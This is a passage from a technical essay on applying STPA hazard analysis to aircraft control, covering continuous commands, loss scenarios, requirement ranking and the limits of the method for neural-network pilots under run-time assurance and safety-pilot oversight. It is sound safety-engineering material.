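An analyst can say when the pilot pressed the return button, but it is harder to time a command that is present throughout the flight and constantly changes. According to Thomas, the neural network that flew the XQ-58A jet had three such outputs: normal acceleration (roughly, how hard the aircraft pulls up), roll rate and throttle. "Not provided" hardly applies to them unless the computer stops working, and "too late" is hard to define when the command has no clear beginning.

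Suppose an aircraft that must not bank more than 60 degrees is already banked at 10 degrees. Its controller commands a roll rate of 30 degrees per second ten times a second, so each command adds three degrees. After 16 commands the bank angle is 58 degrees, and the seventeenth takes it over the limit, even though it is identical to the first. An analyst could describe the problem as an excessive roll rate, a roll applied for too long, or a missing command to stop rolling.

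Leveson and Thomas's questions about quantity and direction help with such commands because they shift attention from whether the controller gives a command to how large the command is. In his dissertation, Thomas recommends simplifying continuous commands in a high-level analysis, keeping only the information that determines whether a constraint will be violated. For the aircraft above, "roll towards the limit", "roll away from it" and "stop rolling" might be enough. He also treats stopping as a separate command. This procedure identified hazardous control actions that earlier analyses had missed, and as a result "applied too long" became part of STPA in 2011.

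McCafferty and Bumgardner had to decide whether to name continuous commands by the aircraft's behaviour, such as a roll command, or by the operator's specific action, such as a stick input. They found that listing general behaviours may lead only to changes in procedures, while listing specific actions can also reveal ways to prevent problems with components. But a specific action must have one clear effect. "Pedal input" was too ambiguous because it could steer the nosewheel, apply the brakes or move the rudder, so they preferred "rudder input" and "nosewheel steering".

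*STPA for continuous controls* (Castilho, Urbina and Andrade, 2018) is a flight-test study of crosswind take-offs in a light aircraft. A crosswind tends to turn the nose into the wind, and the pilot counters this with the rudder. The rudder becomes more effective as the aircraft gains speed, so the pilot has to keep adjusting it. The study identified sequences in which reversing the rudder at the wrong moment could lead to loss of control. A table entry such as "pilot provides left rudder" would not describe this danger well, because left rudder may be correct one second and wrong the next. The entry needs to include the aircraft's motion and the preceding rudder inputs. Because the study covers a human pilot in one manoeuvre, it is stronger evidence that sequences matter than that analysts can list them all for an entire flight.

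For some continuous commands, the analyst can write the context as a formula. Suppose that the banking aircraft keeps rolling at the commanded rate for τ seconds before a new command takes effect. If φ is the present bank angle, φ_max is the limit and p is the commanded roll rate towards the limit, the command is unsafe when

φ + pτ > φ_max.

If τ is half a second, a command of 30 degrees per second adds 15 degrees before the controller can stop the roll, so the command is unsafe once the bank angle exceeds 45 degrees. In the example, this happens at the thirteenth command, four commands before the aircraft crosses the limit. The formula covers both "excessive" and "too long", so the analyst no longer has to choose between them.

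The corresponding constraint is that, at bank angle φ, the controller must not command a roll rate towards the limit φ_max greater than (φ_max − φ)/τ. At a bank angle of 50 degrees, the maximum is 20 degrees per second. This constraint applies equally to a pilot, hand-written software and a neural network. Throttle is harder to constrain this way because the engine takes time to respond and the effect on the flight path builds up gradually, so the context must also include speed, height and any thrust already commanded but not yet delivered.

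## Finding causes and turning them into requirements and tests

The constraint "the remote pilot must provide the return command within t_max seconds" specifies what must happen, but not what could prevent it. In the fourth step of STPA, analysts look for those causes, called loss scenarios, so that they can write requirements that engineers can implement and test.

### Where a cause can lie

For years analysts searched for causes using a diagram of the control loop labelled with common flaws, such as delayed feedback. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) reports that users found this ad hoc compared with the strict format for writing unsafe control actions. His formal method divides the loop into four places where things can go wrong and gives a starting statement for each. The table applies the method to the unsafe control action "The autonomy provides the release command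 while a person is below the drone [H-5]".

| Place | Starting statement | A cause with a failure | A cause without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The camera picture shows the person, but the autonomy commands release | A memory fault corrupts the check for people | The rule checks for people only once, when the drone arrives |
| Feedback | A person is below the drone, but the picture does not show them | The camera freezes | An awning hides the person |
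| Control path | The autonomy does not command release, but the latch receives a release command | Damaged wiring produces a false signal | A command from a moment ago, when the area was clear, arrives late |
| Controlled process | The latch receives no command, but the parcel falls | The latch breaks | A sharp avoiding turn loads the latch beyond its specification |

In the last two rows, the analyst assumes that the controller does the right thing and asks how the same harm could still occur. If the danger is a missing command, these statements are reversed, so that the controller gives the command but the process does not receive it, or receives it and does not respond.

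A flawed process model and a flawed algorithm are both causes within the controller. Thomas also looks there for unsuitable responsibilities, misread inputs, unexpected modes and a second input that conflicts with the correct one. He warns that finding a wrong process model is usually not enough, because designers need to know how it became wrong. For example, the drone's software might start up with the delivery area marked as clear and keep that value until the first picture arrives. The remedy is obvious once the cause is described in that detail, but not if the analyst records only that "the autonomy wrongly treats the area as clear".

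The method also changes the order of the work. Analysts first write the broad statements and look for solutions to them, then add detail and look again. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, a tutorial on the method, calls for the detailed round only where the broad one has not produced a solution. The eight unsafe control actions for the delivery drone's return command would give 8 × 4 = 32 broad statements. A reviewer could see at once if one were missing, but could not as easily tell whether the causes listed under each statement were complete.

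Thomas demonstrates the method on the Mars Polar Lander, whose computer shut down the engines above the surface. In the controller statement, the touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines anyway. This quickly suggests a requirement that the software prevent shutdown without an active landing indication. According to Thomas, the real software lacked that requirement, which contributed to the crash.

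For the feedback statement, he works backwards from the sensor's report to its cause. If the lander is in the air and a working sensor reports touchdown, the sensor must have detected vibration above its threshold. The analyst can then ask the specialists what could shake the footpads that hard during the descent. Their answers would include the unfolding of the legs. Designers could program the computer to ignore early signals or filter out brief ones, or they could choose a sensor that does not rely on vibration.

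Thomas lists 14 applications since 2016, including Robertson's analysis of piloted and unmanned aircraft, and claims that every one found scenarios that people had overlooked. Some were serious, such as flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification. But a second search by any method is likely to find something new, and he doesn't compare two teams that start from the same unsafe control actions when only one uses the formal statements. He acknowledges that the method takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

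### A wave-off with too little fuel

Bowers and Thomas give a teaching example with two controllers in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. An unmanned jet such as the X-47B is landing on an aircraft carrier. Onboard automation flies the approach and can order a wave-off (abandoning the landing). A remote operator can override it with a command to force the landing.

1. At altitude, the aircraft has a high sideslip angle, meaning that the air meets it partly from one side. The automation has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, because the designers considered one redundant.
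2. The software uses sideslip at altitude as an estimate of that crosswind. Its process model therefore contains a crosswind too strong for landing.
3. Its rule is to wave off immediately in such a crosswind. It does not wait for a measurement from lower down, and it gives the crosswind priority over low fuel.
4. The operator knows that fuel is low and has a report that the crosswind at the landing site is acceptable. The automation has confirmed the landing without considering the crosswind, and sends the operator no information about it. The operator expects the aircraft to land and sees no reason to force it.
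5. The automation waves off without warning. The operator requests another landing, the same rule aborts it again, and the override comes late while the fuel runs down.

This can happen without any component failing. The sideslip reading can be accurate, the fuel gauge correct and the radio clear, while the software follows its rule and the operator draws a sensible conclusion from the information available. The automation's unsafe control action is providing a wave-off when fuel is too low, and the operator's is not providing the force-landing command. If both have a correct fuel reading, an analyst using Thomas's scheme starts by looking for causes inside each controller, and from there finds the missing crosswind feedback.

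Bowers and Thomas list flaws and do not write out the requirements. The following would address them.

| Flaw | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The software treats sideslip at altitude as crosswind at the landing site | W-1: The automation must use a current crosswind measurement from the landing site |
| The software aborts before it has a measurement from lower down | W-2: The automation must not wave off for crosswind while it can still safely continue and measure again |
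| The software gives crosswind priority over low fuel | W-3: Before a wave-off, the automation must check that it has fuel for another approach, and must otherwise follow a priority that the stakeholders have agreed |
| The operator receives no warning of the wave-off | W-4: The automation must report an intended wave-off and its reason early enough for the operator to override it |
| The automation confirms a landing without considering crosswind | W-5: The automation must not confirm a landing until it has checked every condition that would make it wave off |
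| The operator requests another landing, which the automation will abort | W-6: The procedure must state when to force a landing instead of requesting another |

W-3 does not require the aircraft to land whenever fuel is low, because the right choice depends on the crosswind. In the example, the strong crosswind at the landing site does not exist, so the aircraft should land. If it did exist, an unmanned jet could veer into people on the deck, and letting it fall into an empty sea might be the lesser loss. W-1 therefore matters most, since neither the automation nor the operator can apply the agreed priority without knowing the actual crosswind.

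### The delivery drone in a stronger wind

In the earlier calculation, the delivery drone was 3 km from base with 330 seconds of battery, an airspeed of 15 m/s and a tailwind of 5 m/s, which left the pilot ten seconds to order a return. Suppose the company has added the countdown, so the pilot sees those ten seconds on the screen, but the real wind is 7 m/s. The drone will fly home at a ground speed of 15 − 7 = 8 m/s, and the return will take 3,000 / 8 = 375 seconds, which is longer than the battery will last.

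The battery will run out after 330 × 8 = 2,640 metres, 360 metres short of base. The formula for the longest safe delay gives

t_max = (8 × 330 − 3,000) / 30 = −12 seconds.

The countdown still shows ten seconds to go, but the last safe moment to command a return passed 12 seconds ago. A pilot who presses the button immediately still commits UCA-5, the late return command. Again, no component has failed, and the software has applied its rule correctly, but to a wrong wind estimate. The estimate may be wrong because the software averages the wind over several minutes to smooth out gusts, so it lags when the wind is rising.

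The drone may already have the information it needs to notice the error. On the way out, its ground speed is 22 m/s and its airspeed 15 m/s, which implies a tailwind of 7 m/s. This suggests the first of two requirements:

- **D-1:** The autonomy must compare ground speed with airspeed throughout the outward flight, and use the resulting wind if it is stronger than the averaged estimate.
- **D-2:** The autonomy must calculate the last safe moment with the estimated wind plus a margin e for error, and must start the return itself if the pilot has not ordered one by then.

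D-2 is still necessary because the wind may strengthen after the drone turns round. With ŵ as the estimated wind, v as the airspeed, b as the remaining battery time and d as the distance from base, the countdown becomes

t = ((v − ŵ − e)b − d) / 2v.

The margin shortens the drone's range. If e is 2 m/s and the wind is actually 5 m/s, the drone turns back about 2,740 metres from base, although it could have gone 3,200 metres. Some customers would then be out of reach, so the company has to choose e deliberately and record it as an assumption.

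The engineers can test these requirements with the same figures. To test D-2 alone, they switch off the comparison in D-1 and fix the estimate at 5 m/s.

| Real wind | What the test checks | The drone passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | The margin covers the error | It turns back no more than 2,736 metres from base, with at least 342 seconds of battery, and reaches base |
| 5 m/s | The margin does not cancel deliveries needlessly | It does not turn back before about 2,740 metres |
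| 9 m/s | The drone responds safely when the error exceeds the margin | It recognises that it cannot reach base and comes down where the fewest people are in danger, as SC-7 requires |

These figures leave out turning, landing and any reserve, so a real test would need larger distances and times. The engineers can set the wind in a simulator but not outdoors, so for a flight test they could wait for a suitable day and give the software a false wind estimate. They could also make the software treat the battery as smaller than it is, so a drone that fails the test still has enough power to land.

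### Scenarios in a flight-test plan

Montes criticises developmental testing for judging safety in the same way as performance, by isolating components and measuring their reliability. He distinguishes hazards caused by the testing process from those caused by the design or its intended use. Giving an aircraft false information, for example, is a hazard that exists only because of the test. Testers mitigate testing hazards in the safety plan for the flights. They identify hazards from the design or its intended use and trace them through development until the product is in service.

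In the delivery drone's wind test, the false battery figure is a hazard of the testing process. If someone forgets to remove it, the drone will start its next customer flight with the wrong battery reading. The test procedure therefore needs a second person to confirm that the correct software settings have been restored. It also needs an area clear of people beneath the route and an agreed battery level at which the test pilot abandons the test and lands. The lagging wind estimate, by contrast, is a design problem. A careful test pilot can keep the flight safe by watching the wind, but the lag must still be reported to the designers because the company's ordinary pilots will not have a test team to help them.

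Bowers and Thomas analysed the XQ-58A shortly before its flights. They found that extra test procedures could address their concerns but tended to be heavy-handed. Testers who receive a finished design may have few other options, and Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design.

Montes compared his approach with conventional test-safety planning and surveyed test professionals about its usefulness. This evidence can show whether testers find the results useful, but not whether the flights become safer.

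### Ranking the results of a large analysis

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers flights by electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome, a much larger system than the delivery drone. The aircraft would carry four to six people, with a pilot on board and no autonomous flight. The control structures include the regulator, air traffic control, the landing sites and the operator, and treat the aircraft as a black box. The paper is therefore more useful as an example of managing a large analysis than as a source of hazards for an autonomous aircraft.

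The team found 317 unsafe control actions and ranked them by priority. It took only the top 110 to the fourth step, where it identified 377 causal factors and derived 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking again, the team had 124 distinct high-priority requirements. Specialists found that no existing regulation, policy or procedure covered 56 of these. Of those 56 gaps, 27 also affect current helicopter operations. One requirement, for example, is for a way to alert air traffic controllers when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not as expected.

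El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, explain the first ranking. It combines two scores. Safety analysts calculate the first as

severity-impact factor = severity × controller level.

Severity runs from 1 to 20, depending on the worst loss the action could cause. The controller level runs from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator, because a regulator's mistake can affect many operators at once.

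For the second score, aviation specialists rate each action on disruption to operations, criticality, difficulty of detection, effect on other organisations, and likelihood. A computer puts the ratings on a common scale, adds them and ranks the actions. It then repeats the ranking 1,000 times, varying each rating at random by up to 10 percent, to test which positions are stable. The two scores form the axes of a five-by-five matrix, and the colour of each cell gives the priority.

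Multiplying severity by controller level can rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. A regulator's late approval of a scheduled flight has a severity of 4 and scores 4 × 6 = 24. A pilot's late landing request while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility has the maximum severity of 20, since everyone on board could die, but scores 20 × 1 = 20. The specialists' ratings partly correct this, and the late approval ends up with a low priority. Even so, the full matrix places a pilot's failure to take control in time to avoid a collision in the lowest band for severity and impact. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that assigning one level to all of a controller's commands may misrepresent their influence. On an unmanned aircraft, the same rule would give the lowest weight to the software that flies it.

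Varying the ratings at random also does little to address disagreement between specialists. Elizebeth and colleagues report that specialists' ratings of the same action differed considerably, and in one comparison two specialists ranked a pair of actions in opposite order. On a three-point scale, varying a rating of 2 by 10 percent gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2, never the 1 or 3 that another specialist might have chosen. A likelihood rating of 0 stays at 0 in every run. The simulation tests only whether a ranking holds when the ratings change slightly, so it can't show whether the ratings are right.

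A further ranking sorts the requirements using the specialists' score and controller level from the first ranking, together with ratings for time, cost, type of requirement and likelihood. Because cost and time affect the result, a highly ranked requirement does not necessarily prevent the greatest danger. Elizebeth and colleagues say that the ranking is meant to set the order of work, and that the remaining requirements will also need analysis.

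### Does ranking bring probability back?

STPA leaves out probabilities, and a ranking that includes likelihood may bring them back. Thomas illustrates the danger with the Mars lander. A safety assessor might assume that three touchdown sensors would have to fail together to mislead the computer, and put the likelihood at 10⁻⁹. The figure could be correct for three independent failures and still be irrelevant, because unfolding the legs can shake working sensors and mislead the computer that way. Ranking the scenarios by this figure would put the real cause of the accident near the bottom.

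The eVTOL ranking is open to this objection because part of its score is a rough judgement of probability. El Badaoui and colleagues say their likelihood rating is not a traditional probability, since it depends on whether existing regulations already mitigate the action. But they also use the words "likely to occur" and "unlikely to occur" in the two possible ratings, and they describe the finished matrix as showing severity and likelihood.

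The problem is worse because the specialists rated likelihood before anyone had looked for causes. If asked how likely the carrier aircraft's automation is to wave off when fuel is too low, a specialist might think of a broken fuel gauge and answer "unlikely". Analysts would find the sideslip example only in the fourth step, and an action with a low rating might never get that far. In the eVTOL study, 207 of the 317 unsafe control actions did not reach that step.

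Ranking by severity alone avoids this problem and needs only the links to losses that analysts have already made. But many actions can lead to death in the worst case, so the top group may still be too large. A team could then write the four broad statements for every action in that group before deciding which need more detail. Thomas reports that specialists in one project suggested causes for a statement in under 15 minutes. At that rate, all 207 actions left out of the eVTOL study would take at most 207 hours (207 × 4 × 15 minutes), which is substantial but not unreasonable for a new form of air transport.

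Probability can be useful later, for the parts of a scenario that have recorded data. The delivery company could compare several months of wind estimates with measurements to learn how often the error exceeds 2 m/s, which would help it choose the margin in D-2. It should not multiply that frequency by a guess at how likely the software is to calculate the wrong turning point, because without the margin, a drone in the situation described will calculate the wrong point every time.

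## Where the method's assumptions strain when the controller is learned

The engineers could correct the delivery drone's turning point because its software stored a labelled estimate of the wind and used it in a formula they could read. A neural network has no such labelled estimate or readable formula. The network that flew the XQ-58A calculated three commands (normal acceleration, roll rate and throttle) many times a second from the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects.

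Imagine a small network of this kind, with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs. Its whole calculation is

h₁ = σ(W₁o + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), a = W₃h₂ + b₃,

where o is the observation, a is the set of three commands, σ is a fixed curve, and the W and b terms are the parameters that training adjusts. There are 21 × 64 + 65 × 64 + 65 × 3 = 5,699 of them. STPA makes six assumptions about a controller that such a network strains.

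| Assumption | How an ordinary autopilot meets it | Where the analysis suffers if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts can name what is in the process model and compare it with the feedback | An estimator calculates labelled quantities, such as bank angle and wind | Fourth step |
| Analysts can state the control algorithm | Engineers wrote the control law and the rules for changing mode | Fourth step |
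| Control actions are separate and meaningful | Modes such as "hold height" have names and starting times | Third step |
| Analysts can list the unsafe contexts in the designers' terms | The software's rules use much the same variables as the context table | Third step, and the choice of tests |
| Engineers can build a constraint into the controller | They add a line of code that limits the command | Requirements from the third and fourth steps |
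| The controller that analysts examined is the one that flies | Each new version comes with a record of the changed lines | Fourth step, whose results go out of date |

### The process model and the control algorithm

Hobbs and colleagues explain that in a conventional autopilot, the process model may be some form of estimator and the control algorithm may be any traditional controller design. The small network has no memory, so all its information about the present comes from the 20 inputs in the current observation. Analysts can compare those inputs with the aircraft's true state. But a process model also includes how the aircraft responds to commands, and in the network that information is spread across the parameters.

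The banking aircraft from the third step has a 60-degree limit and a half-second delay before a new command takes effect. If the simulator used in training had a delay of only 0.2 seconds, an aircraft rolling at 30 degrees per second would roll another 6 degrees after the command to stop, so the network could learn to give that command at 54 degrees. The real aircraft would then roll another 15 degrees and reach 69. In a hand-written autopilot, an analyst could find the figure 0.2 in the code and ask the test pilots whether it was right. In the network, the short delay would have influenced the parameters during training, but no single parameter would contain the figure.

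Engineers can search the network for internal values that correlate with a quantity such as wind speed. A strong correlation would show that the network contains this information, but not that its commands depend on it.

The control algorithm differs slightly because engineers can state it completely. Three equations and 5,699 numbers determine the command for every observation, but nobody can read them and see when a command would be wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which this kind of reading would have helped. On a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed, and because an antenna stood between the dummy and the target, it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about the substitution, but it was a deliberate design feature,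 so an analyst could have found it. If a network learned a similar behavior in training, no design document would mention it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways in which a control algorithm can be inadequate: its specification is flawed, its implementation is flawed, or it no longer suits a process that has changed. A learned controller has no specified algorithm to check for the first two. Analysts can still ask whether the aircraft has changed since training, for example because it carries a heavier payload. But if the feedback was correct and the command was wrong, the only certain explanation is that the network's parameters produced that command, which is true of every command it gives and does not suggest a remedy.

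### Commands and contexts

At ten calculations a second, the network outputs 18,000 values in a ten-minute flight. A conventional autopilot also gives continuous commands, but named decisions usually govern them. Its log might show when it changed from "follow the lead" to "break away", and an analyst can ask whether that was too late. When a network turns away from another aircraft, the log shows only changing accelerations and roll rates, so the analyst has to decide when the avoidance began before judging whether it was late.

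*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, runs into this problem in its analysis of a drone. Its table of unsafe control actions lists "obstacle avoidance" as the control action, although avoidance is a pattern of flight that can take many individual commands. The paper suggests that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term. The new term works as long as the analysts also write down how they recognise the pattern. Otherwise, two people could look at the same flight and disagree about whether the action was missing, late or too weak.

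Some commands from a learned agent, however, are discrete and fit the usual four types of unsafe control action. In the control structure that Bowers and Thomas drew for the XQ-58A, for example, the agent can also request control and disable itself.

The contexts in the third step carry over to a learned controller better than the commands do. Whether a roll towards the limit is dangerous depends on the aircraft's bank angle and response, not on what commanded the roll. Problems arise when analysts merge rows whose differences don't affect the hazard, because those differences can still change what the network does. For example, it should not matter whether another aircraft is on the left or the right, but the network may have been trained on far more traffic on the left and respond badly to traffic on the right. The merged row still describes the danger correctly, but it is a poor guide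 to testing because one test from the left no longer covers both cases.

Testing every possible observation is also infeasible. If each of the 20 inputs could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ observations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise warn that analysing the agent's entire range of states and actions quickly becomes intractable.

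### Constraints that training only encourages

The roll-rate limit derived earlier was (φ_max − φ)/τ. In a conventional autopilot, a programmer can cap commands at that value. Engineers training a network can instead add a penalty to the reward for exceeding the limit, and training balances that penalty against the other rewards.

Suppose steep turns earn two extra points per flight but break the bank limit once in a thousand flights, for a penalty of 1,000 points. The average penalty is one point per flight, so training favours the steep turns. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points makes the average ten points per flight, so training favours shallower turns, but only if the simulated flights include the situation in which the violation occurs. Some training methods treat constraints separately from the reward. According to Senczyszyn and colleagues, these methods bound the probability of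 a violation, which is still weaker than the "must not" in an STPA constraint.

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "soft safety constraints" for desirable conditions that the Have Leash safety pilot monitors and that engineers would use in training the network. One is that within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Another is that the wingman should stay 50 feet away from the lead's path over the past 60 seconds, because of its jet wash. Crossing the wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause loss of control. The run-time assurance does not enforce these constraints, so the safety pilot, who decides when to intervene, must be told that it doesn't.

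An analyst who writes "the network must not exceed 60 degrees of bank" should identify what enforces that limit. If only training enforces it, the constraint is soft, however it is worded. If the constraint has to be hard, a function outside the network can limit the network's commands, and the control structure should show that function as responsible for the constraint.

### Controllers that change in service

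When engineers revise a conventional autopilot, a reviewer can concentrate on the changed lines and whatever depends on them. Retraining the network can alter all 5,699 of its parameters, including those that produced good behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. The unsafe control actions remain valid, since they describe the aircraft and its surroundings, but the evidence about when the network issues them comes from the old version.

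The analysis can also become outdated when a network with frozen parameters flies in new conditions. Engineers trained the XQ-58A's agents in simulation before moving them to the real aircraft, which a separate programme had developed. The same parameters then operated in conditions for which the simulated flights were only partial evidence.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour during operation. The paper divides such a system into a managed system, which does the work, such as flying, and a managing system, which changes the managed system's settings or structure. The managing system monitors and analyses the situation, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge about the system, its environment and its goals. In STAMP's terms, the managing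 system is another controller and the store is its process model.

The analysts then classify each kind of change, or adaptation, by its effect on safety. The examples in this table are invented and involve a jet that can change its own flight software.

| Type | Definition | Example | What analysts must also consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety-critical functions | Compress recorded data more heavily | Monitoring takes processor time from a critical task |
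| I | Selects from options shown in advance to be safe in all conditions | Change between two fully assured policies | A defect or corrupted data leads to an option outside the safe set |
| II | Selects from options that are safe only under stated conditions | Use a policy assured only in light wind | The wind information is late, missing or wrong |
| III | Uses options that nobody could show to be safe in advance | Continue training in flight | The change to a fail-safe setting is late or missing; the goals are outdated or conflict |

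Diemert and Weber applied the method to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an unmanned underwater vehicle. The underwater vehicle generates new combinations of speed and sensor settings while it operates, so its changes are Type III. In one scenario, a sensor slows down and the managing system receives a correct report of this. But the stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so the system selects a speed that is too high for the sensor, and the vehicle records inaccurate measurements. For this vehicle, they found 45 unsafe control actions, 60 loss scenarios and 50 possible mitigations.

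The advantage over an ordinary analysis is that this one also treats the software making the changes as a possible cause of hazards. Diemert and Weber observe that earlier methods mostly assumed this software would make its changes as intended. Diemert and Weber did not test whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether ordinary STPA would have found as much.

For learned controllers, their classification is more useful than their search for causes. Few trained policies could qualify for Type I, which requires showing that they are safe in every condition the aircraft might meet. Type II is more realistic, but the aircraft must recognise when it has left the assured conditions. In Type III, the underwater vehicle can check its options during a mission because it has explicit models of its sensors and motion. A jet that retrained its network in flight would have to assess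 thousands of new parameters before using them, and an explicit store of knowledge would not make those parameters readable. Freezing the network before take-off avoids this problem, but engineers must still decide which earlier results a retrained version invalidates.

### How much of STPA remains

STPA's first step, identifying losses and hazards, does not change when the controller is learned. A midair collision is still a loss, and too little separation is still a hazard, whether the cause is a pilot, a written rule or a neural network. Senczyszyn and colleagues keep this step unchanged in their adaptation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, also derives its constraints by inverting hazards in the usual way.

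There is more disagreement about the second step. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a presentation by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), states that STPA is "not sufficient" for reinforcement learning because the agent learns the whole task from end to end and has no separate control elements to draw. This is a good objection to drawing the inside of the network, but analysts can still draw what surrounds it. Bowers and Thomas treated the XQ-58A's agent as a single box, which required no knowledge of its parameters, and still found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status. The "autonomy mode" shown to the pilot did not always mean that the agent was in control.

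*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly defends the method by objecting to analysing components separately. That objection is a reason to use STPA on a system containing a network, but it doesn't help explain the network's own mistakes.

The fourth step, identifying loss scenarios, is therefore affected most. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) survey 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. They list 14 that did not modify the method and only two that included the development process in the control structure. They argue that analysts can normally stop at the level of a whole component because engineers understand ordinary components well. The cause of a network's failure may instead lie in its data, training or architecture, and observing the failure in operation may not reveal it. Their extension, DeepSTPA,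 adds these possible causes to the analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues look for loss scenarios by experiment and can link failures statistically to conditions such as wind, but they acknowledge that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

### The comparison with pilots

STPA has included people from the start, even though nobody can read a pilot's control algorithm either. Barrett and colleagues defend the method with this comparison, writing that humans and AI systems are both "grown" and both depend on very large neural networks that are "somewhat inscrutable black boxes". Thomas (2018) likewise uses the same control loop for people and computers.

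Analyses of human controllers show that designers can do a lot to prevent accidents without a theory of the individual's mind. Thomas gives the example of a car's gear lever that springs back to the same position after each use. The US road safety regulator found that it gave drivers poor feedback and made it easier to select the wrong gear. The Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software prevented the car from rolling away by applying the parking brake if the driver got out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends the same approach for products with machine-learning components, which is to add another controller where one may be unreliable and then repeat the analysis.

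France's extension for human operators, which Stoll applied to the Safety Pilot, goes further into the causes. France and Thomas (2017) use it in *Engineering for Humans* to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate at the time. They apply it to pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, with scenarios from Air France 447, the airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. France also shows in her thesis on the extension, *Engineering for humans*, that analysts can use it to compare how different designs would affect an operator's behaviour.

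This works because analysts already know a lot about people. They know that pilots get distracted, confuse modes and expect equipment to work as it has before, so they can write a plausible scenario without knowing what happens inside a particular pilot's brain. For a trained network, analysts know some broad weaknesses, such as poor performance in conditions unlike the training data. Knowing these helps them decide where to look but seldom explains why a particular network commands a left roll at a particular moment. The extension's account of how people form and update beliefs may not describe the network at all.

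Pilots can also answer questions. Their explanations are sometimes wrong, but an investigator can compare them with the recordings and with what other pilots say. The Have Leash design includes a signal that carries the network's status or an explanation of its plan. Engineers would have to build that function, because a network trained to output three flight commands does not also produce explanations. They would then have to check whether the explanation matched what determined the commands.

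A test team also cannot brief a learned controller or give it procedures as it would a pilot. If the team discovers that the wingman should keep farther from the lead, it can tell a pilot before the next flight, but with a learned controller it would have to retrain the network or change the limits around it. In the XQ-58A tests, the test team itself was briefed on what unsafe behaviour to expect from the agent. People do not always follow procedures, as the unused checklist at Nogales showed, but a pilot who knows the reason for a rule can sometimes apply it to a case its author did not foresee.

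Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in speed, optimisation pressure and how far deception can spread. Speed matters most for this controller. If a remote pilot takes two seconds to notice a bad roll and disable the agent, the network issues 20 more sets of commands in that time, and an aircraft rolling at 30 degrees per second rolls another 60 degrees. Barrett and colleagues also leave automated AI controllers out of their detailed analysis, in which a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. Their comparison with people is therefore a reason to try STPA on a network that flies an aircraft, but it doesn't show that STPA works there.

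The network is in one way easier to study than a pilot, because engineers can give it the same observation twice, change a single input, or run it through a million simulated flights. A pilot repeating an emergency that often would learn from it or get tired. But this repeatability also makes a flaw more dangerous in service, because every aircraft with that version of the network has it, whereas two pilots may respond differently to the same situation.

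Experiments can thus replace some of what analysts know about people, if the simulator is realistic enough. Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" instead of using experiments to predict its behavior, and asked whether the protections around it would be sufficient. This avoids an unsupported claim about why the network would fail, but it also ignores any benefit from good training, so safety depends entirely on the limits and people outside the network.

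## Analysing the limits placed around a neural-network pilot

An analyst checks the protections around a neural network that could output any command by starting with the worst one, such as a full roll towards the lead aircraft at close range. The analyst then asks who or what would notice, whether they would act in time, and what could prevent them from acting. These are ordinary STPA questions, and most of them concern people, or software that engineers wrote and can read.

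This strategy makes retraining less of a problem, because an analysis that does not assume the network behaves correctly remains valid when the network changes, as long as its outputs and the limits around it stay the same.

Two published analyses focus on the limits in this way. Hobbs and colleagues analysed Have Leash, the hypothetical test in which a network flies a wingman into formation, before anyone had built the system. Bowers and Thomas analysed the XQ-58A jet shortly before it flew, when the design was already fixed.

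### Who can change a command in Have Leash

The wingman would be one of two research aircraft, the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Calspan Learjet 25. Both can imitate the handling of other aircraft and already have an envelope protection monitor, which gives control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds a limit on a quantity such as airspeed, roll rate, load factor or angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

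Between the network and the control surfaces, Hobbs and colleagues place a run-time assurance filter and a control selector.

| Element | What it sends | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw, to the filter | Position reports for the wingman, the lead and other aircraft; settings from the crew |
| Run-time assurance filter | The network's command if it is safe, otherwise the closest safe one, to the selector | The network's command; the same position reports; the minimum separation and the geofence (the boundary of the permitted area) |
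| Control selector | Either the filter's command or the safety pilot's, to the airframe | The monitor's order |
| Envelope protection monitor | An order to use the filter's command or the pilot's, to the selector | The aircraft's state; the pilot's request for control |
| Safety pilot | Flight commands, to the selector; a request for control, to the monitor | The view outside; instruments; the status of the filter and the monitor |

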